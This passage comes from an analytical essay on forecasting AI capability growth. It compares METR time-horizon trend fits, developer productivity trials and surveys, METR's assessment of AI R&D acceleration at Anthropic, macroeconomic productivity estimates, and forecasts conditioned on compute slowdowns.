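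Ge and colleagues also proved more generally that if overall ability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each component passes its inflection point, and hardly at all after the last. A long record of exponential growth is therefore compatible with a series of technologies whose gains each level off. Keeping up the pace requires new technologies, and we can't tell from the record whether they will arrive.

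The evidence for this particular plateau was weaker than the fit suggests. The single sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential and 14 for the two-part model. But these errors are for the same 15 systems used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has more parameters than the exponential.

The error measure also favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. On their measure, a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4 (5.4 minutes). The sigmoid therefore mostly follows the last year or so of data.

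Another result from Ge and colleagues shows that the comparison means little. A version of their two-part model with exponentials instead of sigmoids had a typical error of 54 minutes, three times that of METR's single exponential. Yet this version can match a single exponential almost exactly if its reasoning term is made negligible. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to passes and failures but then scored it on horizons.

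They acknowledge these problems, call continued exponential growth plausible, and say that their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

### What the 2026 horizons rule out

The single sigmoid predicted a specific ceiling on the horizon, because a sigmoid levels off at exactly twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A sigmoid that passes between those values at an inflection point on 6 June has a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

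By the time the paper appeared, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, although the 95% interval extended down to 170. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, which is entirely above the sigmoid's ceiling. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours, eight times the ceiling. There have been about four doublings since June 2025, whereas the sigmoid allowed only one.

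Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large miss. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human times in METR's new suite are mostly estimates, so the 27-hour horizon could be well off. But even if it were too high by a factor of 2.3, the figure ErnestScribbler found for a large systematic error, the horizon would still be more than three times the ceiling.

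The two-part model is harder to reject. Extending METR's old trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of roughly six and a half hours in early July 2026, when the model's projection was due to flatten. Reasoning could then add at most one more doubling, so if base ability had almost levelled off, the ceiling would be around 13 hours. METR measured about twice that in November. This is evidence against the model, but a single horizon estimate could be off by a factor of two, and only a few months have passed since the predicted flattening.

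The sigmoid's growth rate also fits poorly. A sigmoid's proportional growth is $\delta_1(1-\sigma)$, which falls to half its initial value by the inflection point. The reasoning component's doubling time should therefore have been twice as long by June 2026 as at the start. METR instead found horizons doubling every 3.6 months, faster than the trend the two-part model was tracking.

Joining METR's two suites can make progress appear to slow, but the apparent slowdown depends on a measurement that METR itself considers unreliable. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February to 27 hours in November takes 1.2 doublings, at about eight months each. But if Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, METR's figure for private tasks after correcting for noisy human times, the same period contains 2.3 doublings, at about four months each.

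None of this rules out a later plateau. Moss's saturating curve, which puts the ceiling on ability rather than hours, only requires the horizon to stay below one month, and 27 hours is well below that. The 2026 horizons also can't show whether another technology will take over when training for reasoning yields less.

### Where the trend starts

A forecaster who chooses an exponential still has to decide which years to fit. That decision reflects a view about whether the process that produced the early data is still at work. METR's January release shows how much this choice matters. The waits in the table start from a horizon of 27 hours.

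| Data from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Wait for a working month | Wait for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 17 months | 5.4 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 11 months | 3.6 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 8 months | 2.4 years |

The waits use the enlarged suite's doubling times. For 2019, that series borrows the horizons of the three oldest systems from the original suite.

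The 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days using data from 2019 onward on the original suite, and 107 to 161 days using data from 2023 onward on the enlarged suite. These intervals don't overlap, so a forecaster who reports only one of them excludes every value in the other.

The long window has more data and averages over several changes in how companies build AI, so forecasters who use it are less likely to mistake a burst for a trend. The short window is better if the way companies build AI has changed permanently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the data since 2023 because he is modeling the use of frontier AI in research, which companies were doing in those years. His range for horizon growth excludes the 2019–2025 rate. The choice makes little difference in his case. AI research can accelerate itself in his model only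 if a ratio measuring returns to capability progress exceeds 1, and the slower trend would lower his central estimate of that ratio from 3.45 to about 2.3, which is still above 1.

Doubling times estimated over very short windows are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, with newer systems and more tasks, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

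METR obtained the latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, on a newer and harder set of tasks, so it can't safely be compared with the earlier figures. It is shorter than the 131 days since 2023, which would suggest that progress has sped up, but longer than the 89 days since 2024, which would suggest that it has slowed down.

### Tests for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress was accelerating, using four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data, scoring its predictions for the next six months, then adding one more observation and repeating. This tests a forecast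 better than checking how closely a curve follows the data used to fit it.

Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, did best across them. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

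Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely, because several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. A six-month test has little power to distinguish them. Under the bend formula above, with three years of data, the gap between a straight line and a slightly bent one is only 2.6 times as large half a year ahead as it is within the data, but 17 times as large three years ahead.

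Acceleration also has no clear meaning on scales like these. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that words such as "exponential" and "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. This matters in practice because Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's enlarged suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 nine months later, mostly through the easier range.

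However, the easy stretch probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. METR's published horizons track Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale, and Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use human times, also shows a speed-up.

A sudden break also depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual curve does, because a smooth rescaling can turn a steady rise into an accelerating one but can't create or remove a break. Suppose a score $y$ rises at a rate $v_1$ just before some date and $v_2$ just after it. On any smooth rescaling $f(y)$, the rates become $f'(y)v_1$ and $f'(y)v_2$, so their ratio is still $v_2/v_1$.

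Two measures of the same ability should show the same break in trend. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The mismatch could be noise, or the two measures could cover skills in which progress accelerated by different amounts. In either case, the evidence that progress accelerated during 2024 is stronger than the evidence about how much it accelerated.

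Forecasters need to know whether that was a single step or the start of a continuing acceleration. If reasoning models moved progress onto a faster but steady path, $d$ is 1 from here on, and ten doublings from a 3.6-month start take three years. If doublings keep getting shorter at $d = 0.9$, the same ten take just under two years. Both are consistent with what Epoch AI found, so a combined projection has to give weight to each. Slower growth also needs some weight, since part of the faster pace may have come from spending increases that companies can't sustain.

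## From test scores to effects on work and the economy

Even a forecaster who knew exactly when AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon would not know how much faster anyone would then work. Suppose a worker gives every task to an AI first. Writing the request and checking the result take a share $r$ of the time the task would take by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. When it fails, the worker does the task by hand after all. The average task then takes $r + (1-p)$ of its original time, so the *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work, is

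$$U = \frac{1}{r + 1 - p}$$

On tasks as long as the system's 50% horizon, a worker with $r = 0.2$ works 1.4 times as fast with AI, while a worker with $r = 0.6$ takes 10% longer than without it. The horizon is the same for both because it depends only on $p$. The value of $r$ depends on the job, for instance on how much unwritten background the AI needs and how hard its mistakes are to spot.

Success rates can also be lower on real work than on tests. A METR note linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the projects they were written for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, not coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. They want companies to track more direct measures, such as how researchers divide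 their time. For now, most of the evidence comes from a few trials, some surveys and counts of code.

### Two trials with software developers

Early experiments used tasks that were easy to specify and check. Peng and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 56% less time. But Becker, Rush and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), point out that this task is unusual for software work and that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Studies of real workplaces found gains of 14 to 51%, but they measured quantities such as lines of code, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

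Becker and colleagues designed METR's first developer trial to avoid both problems. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not change what counted as a task.

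Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The participants knew their large, mature projects very well and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models. The participants' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

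METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

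METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

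For the developers who took part, the held-back tasks can raise the overall uplift only by a limited amount. Suppose these tasks make up a fifth of a developer's work, measured by the time it would take without AI, and AI makes them ten times faster. If the rest gets the measured uplift of 1.2, then 100 hours of work take $80/1.2 + 20/10 \approx 69$ hours, an overall uplift of 1.46. Even if AI did the held-back tasks instantly, the uplift would be only 1.5. There is no such bound for the developers who did not take part, and they may be the ones who most resemble the staff of AI companies.

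### What people say about their own speed-up

A survey can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but it relies on their ability to imagine working without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR worded the question. People with a fast tool use it for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may save days by having AI build an interactive dashboard, but the dashboard adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

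Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

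Anthropic's surveys of its own staff show a much steeper rise. Reported coding uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The surveys that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one published with their successor, Mythos Preview, was a poll of 130 people on Slack. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic's February risk report used such a survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

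Lifland and colleagues agree that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth in their estimates is still informative unless the bias has been growing too. They measure growth by how long the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) takes to double. An increase from 0.25 to 3 is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was further ahead than Anthropic's long-term trend would suggest.

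However, this measure is very sensitive to bias when the starting value is close to 1. The developers in METR's first trial thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is also an uplift of 1.25, but their true uplift was 0.84. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by the same factor in both surveys, their true uplift rose from 0.84 to 2.7, and the gain has no doubling time because it was negative at the start. If they overstated it by a factor of only 1.2, their true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the gain doubled about every five weeks. A constant bias can therefore lead to an overestimate of the uplift and an underestimate of how fast the gain is growing.

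Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate for August was an uplift of 2. He treats METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and gives some weight to the survey's 4. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on his judgement of how far to trust two flawed sources, and neither provides much evidence about where the true uplift falls between 1.04 and 4.

### From more code to more research

Companies can count their staff's output without asking anyone to guess what it would have been without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

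Kwa (2026), in a July note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, asks what an eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's total output. He starts with a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function. If researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time on coding before AI, code output has grown by a factor $M$, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

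With half of the time spent on coding, the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but changing that assumption has surprisingly little effect on the estimated uplift. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers will spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they then need AI to make each hour of coding at least 20 times as productive, which frees a lot of time for thinking. If code can largely replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.75 in one case and 3.1 in the other.

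The share of time spent on coding matters more. Kwa uses one half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a share of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 0.7 would give 4.3.

The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. AI can use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI, although that figure comes from only ten people. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa also considers the possibility that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code. With both adjustments, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5.

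Research speeds up by less than researchers do, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research could be proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power fixed, a labour uplift of 2.5 would then make research about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

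In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

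The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The 95% interval covers only parameter uncertainty, and METR obtained results below its lower end by making different structural choices.

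When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Unreleased models are an important part of the case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that they rule out a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, a reading that someone who saw only the public models could defend. Including the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

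METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. This is more than outsiders usually get, but they can examine only the 1.9 and not METR's other reasons for believing in a doubling. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so that evidence is not decisive either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

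The acceleration is more certain than AI's share of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The team guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording gave a different impression. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"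 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute is still growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast to double the total. If compute supplied only a third of the earlier progress, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration. She did not work on METR's assessment and saw only the public version.

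Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra then raises this figure to allow for diminishing returns, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She estimates an uplift of perhaps 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

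Greenblatt's formula requires a labour uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling. Much of the difference from Cotra's figure comes from how they define progress, since his formula concerns the speed of research and her calculation concerns capabilities, including gains from bigger training runs. The rest comes from her allowance for diminishing returns. If a forecaster read that AI has "doubled progress" and put a labour uplift of 2 into a model, that figure would be far too low by either calculation.

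Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her figure. This is weak support because people have judged their own speed-up badly before. When staff reported an uplift of 4 from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Either the models have improved enormously since then, or the staff's estimate and Cotra's are both too high.

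The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Evidence | What it measures | Estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer trial, early 2025 | Speed on chosen tasks | 0.84 | Outdated; 16 people |
| Second developer trial, reported February 2026 | Speed on chosen tasks | 1.04 and 1.2 | Too low |
| Survey of 349 technical workers, spring 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high |
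| Anthropic staff surveys | Speed of coding | 1.25, then 4 | Probably too high |
| Code counts at Anthropic, mid-2026 | Researcher's total output | About 2.5 | Depends on the value of the extra code |
| Assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Pace of capability progress | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Mostly well-specified tasks |

The numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people, dates and quantities. Open-source developers with the tools of late 2025 could well have had an uplift of 1.3 while Anthropic's researchers, with unreleased models and far more computing power, had several times that a year later. These differences also mean that a forecaster can't average the numbers.

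### Success rates on real work

AI companies have also begun to publish how often their systems succeed at the tasks that staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to attack forecasts that extend METR's trend. He compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmark scores imply for the same models. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, he puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

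The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from a measurement by METR. One objection that Naam discusses is that this index may not be the right measure. The objection has force, because METR's own figure of up to 27 hours, published in late November, is for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it is less than three hours. That is still 13 or 14 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes, but far less than the 133 times implied by 26.7 hours.

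Another result from OpenAI suggests a gap of the same size. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working on their own, completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks. A logistic curve through that result and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has a 50% horizon of just over two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. The curve's slope is about 0.6, the same as for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite. The agreement could be partly luck, because success may be counted differently in the two internal figures.

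Some of the remaining gap may be due to impossible requests, another objection that Naam discusses. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to make a hopeless idea work. If 15% of real requests are impossible, an AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the task length at which an AI succeeds on 94% of possible requests is a tenth of the length at which it succeeds on 80% of them. The 50% horizon would fall by less than half. Impossible requests on this scale could therefore explain most of a 13-fold gap at 80% success, but only a small part of the gap at 50%.

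A third possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is a high rate for difficult work, but nobody can convert it into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks were. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

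OpenAI's own reports support Naam's main point that real work goes less smoothly than benchmarks suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showed that agents were succeeding more often than in January on researchers' tasks of most lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the unclear ones. Counting the assisted tasks as successes will give a much longer time horizon than counting only unaided work, as METR's tests do.

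On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the software that runs finished models. A single horizon for "research" averages over such differences, so it will change whenever researchers give agents a different mix of work.

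This makes Naam's other claim harder to judge. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. If he is right, forecasts based on METR's doubling time give dates that are too early for real work, and the error grows for more distant dates. But OpenAI's September report says that researchers had begun to delegate harder and longer tasks as the agents improved. They may also have begun to choose harder tasks of the same length, in which case success rates could stay flat while the agents got better. Testing each new model on the same sample of past requests would separate changes in the agents from changes in task difficulty.

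OpenAI adds that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of activity. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and each experimenter was running more experiments than ever. But the company's supply of computing power had also grown, and as agents speed up some of the work, researchers spend a larger share of their time on the tasks agents do badly.

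### From a few studies to the whole economy

Economic projections face the same problem with much less data per job. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known attempt to get from task-level studies to national productivity. It relies on a standard result, Hulten's theorem, according to which a small cost saving on some tasks raises *total factor productivity* (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by the saving times those tasks' share of the economy. In simplified form,

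$$\Delta \text{TFP} = s \cdot f \cdot w \cdot c$$

Here $s$ is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, $f$ the fraction of them that firms will find it profitable to automate within ten years, $w$ labour's share of the cost, and $c$ the saving in labour costs. Acemoglu's values give

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.535 \times 0.27 \approx 0.0066$$

The projected gain is 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu considered even this too high because the early studies covered tasks that were easy to learn, so he lowered it to less than 0.53%.

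The 27% saving is the average from two studies. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, about 450 professionals did short writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that about 5,000 customer-support workers at one company resolved 14% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Neither study tested the kind of AI agents that companies now use.

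Using other published savings changes the result considerably. The 4% from METR's second trial would give a gain of 0.1% over ten years, and the 56% from the web-server experiment would give 1.4%. Figures for programmers can't be assumed to hold for the whole economy, but they show how sensitive the result is. Even if AI did the affected tasks at no cost ($c = 1$), the gain would be only 2.4%, because the other inputs confine automation to less than 5% of tasks.

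The fraction of tasks that firms automate therefore matters more than the savings measured in trials. Raising $f$ from 0.23 to 1 increases the gain from 0.66% to 2.9%. If the labour saving is also 75%, which corresponds to an uplift of 4, the gain is 8%. Yet there is less evidence for $s$ and $f$ than for $c$. The exposed share, $s$, comes from people and a language model rating job descriptions, and the profitable fraction, $f$, comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology. The formula is also meant for small changes and leaves out new products and faster research. If AI speeds up science as much as METR's assessment suggests it is speeding up AI research, the formula may omit the largest effects.

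In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with other inputs from the literature and estimated a productivity gain from AI of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The top of the range is about 18 times the bottom, even though only the inputs vary.

A 2025 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a narrower range. It projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in the most exposed large economies, such as the United States and Britain. The range comes from different scenarios for how quickly firms adopt AI and how capable it becomes, so it mostly reflects scenario and structural uncertainty. It does not account for possible errors in how the underlying studies measured the savings.

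National statistics can't yet show which projection is right, because growth varies so much from year to year. US output per hour grew by an average of about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but it fell by more than 1% in 2022 and rose by more than 2% in 2024. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, an average over $n$ years has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, and an extra contribution of $x$ points reaches two standard errors only after $(3/x)^2$ years. The top of the OECD's range, 1.3 points, would take a little over five years to detect. The bottom, 0.4 points, would take 56 years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than 1,800.

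## Scenario uncertainty about choices not yet made

How much AI adds to growth in the OECD's projection depends partly on how quickly firms adopt it, and most firms haven't decided that yet. Better measurement can improve the estimate of how quickly METR's horizon has doubled since 2023, but it can't reveal what firms will do in 2028, because they will decide later, for reasons that may not exist yet. Investment in AI, the supply of chips, regulation and deliberate slowdowns are uncertain in the same way.

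Physical limits narrow these choices but don't settle them. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that by 2030 companies could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. They will do so only if investors expect a return and authorities let data centres have the electricity and water they need. Precedents for the speed of adoption differ widely. Sarma and colleagues mention ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, and electricity, which took decades to produce measurable productivity gains.

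Published forecasts can also influence these choices, though they cannot change the past doubling time. An investor who reads that AI will soon do the work of a research department may spend more, and a government that reads the same forecast may restrict the technology.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasters usually handle such choices by *conditioning*, which means assuming that people will choose in a certain way and forecasting what would follow. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". On that condition, their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a forecast can remain very uncertain even after the forecaster has assumed what people will choose.

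In November, Lifland and colleagues instead assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a weaker condition. If investors lost confidence and halved their spending, development would no longer be as fast as technically feasible, but nobody would have slowed it deliberately. If both conditions are taken literally, a late arrival after such a slump would count against the November forecast but not the August one.

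The November headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", has no condition. Someone who sees only the headline will take a forecast about a world without a slowdown for a forecast about the actual world. The difference between the two depends on how likely a slowdown is. If $A$ is the event, $S$ a slowdown and $N$ no slowdown, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid N)\,P(N) + P(A \mid S)\,P(S)$$

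Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. Accounting for a possible slowdown makes the event unlikely rather than likely, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. The overall figure also omits the difference between 60% and 10%, which a government considering a slowdown would most want to know.

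### The same trend with slower growth in computing power

A conditional forecast is most useful when it comes with a rule for what happens if the condition changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a rule for computing power. They assume that the horizon depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of these two factors, the horizon grows at the rate

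$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. In a standard economic model of research, algorithmic progress settles at $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. Here $g_E$ is the growth rate of experimental compute, $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, then

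$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The coefficient of $g$ is constant, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

This result assumes that computing power, rather than labour, limits research. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their successors' algorithms ever faster without more chips. The result also assumes that the split between training and experiments stays the same and that $\gamma$ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked the last assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top, and they don't consider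 this evidence decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033, and the delay at 80% reliability was seven years. The trend has sped up since they wrote, so these dates are too late, but the rule can be applied to newer figures.

This example uses METR's November figures, a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, and assumes that the growth of computing power halves in January 2028. If a milestone was originally $m$ months away and the slowdown starts after $s$ months, the rest of the wait takes twice as long, so the delay is $m - s$ months. The 80% horizon is again a tenth of the 50% horizon.

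| Milestone | Growth continues | Growth halves in January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | September 2027 | September 2027 | None |
| Working month, 80% success | September 2028 | May 2029 | 8 months |
| Working year, 50% success | October 2028 | Mid-2029 | 9 months |
| Ten doublings (14 working years), 50% success | November 2029 | October 2031 | 23 months |
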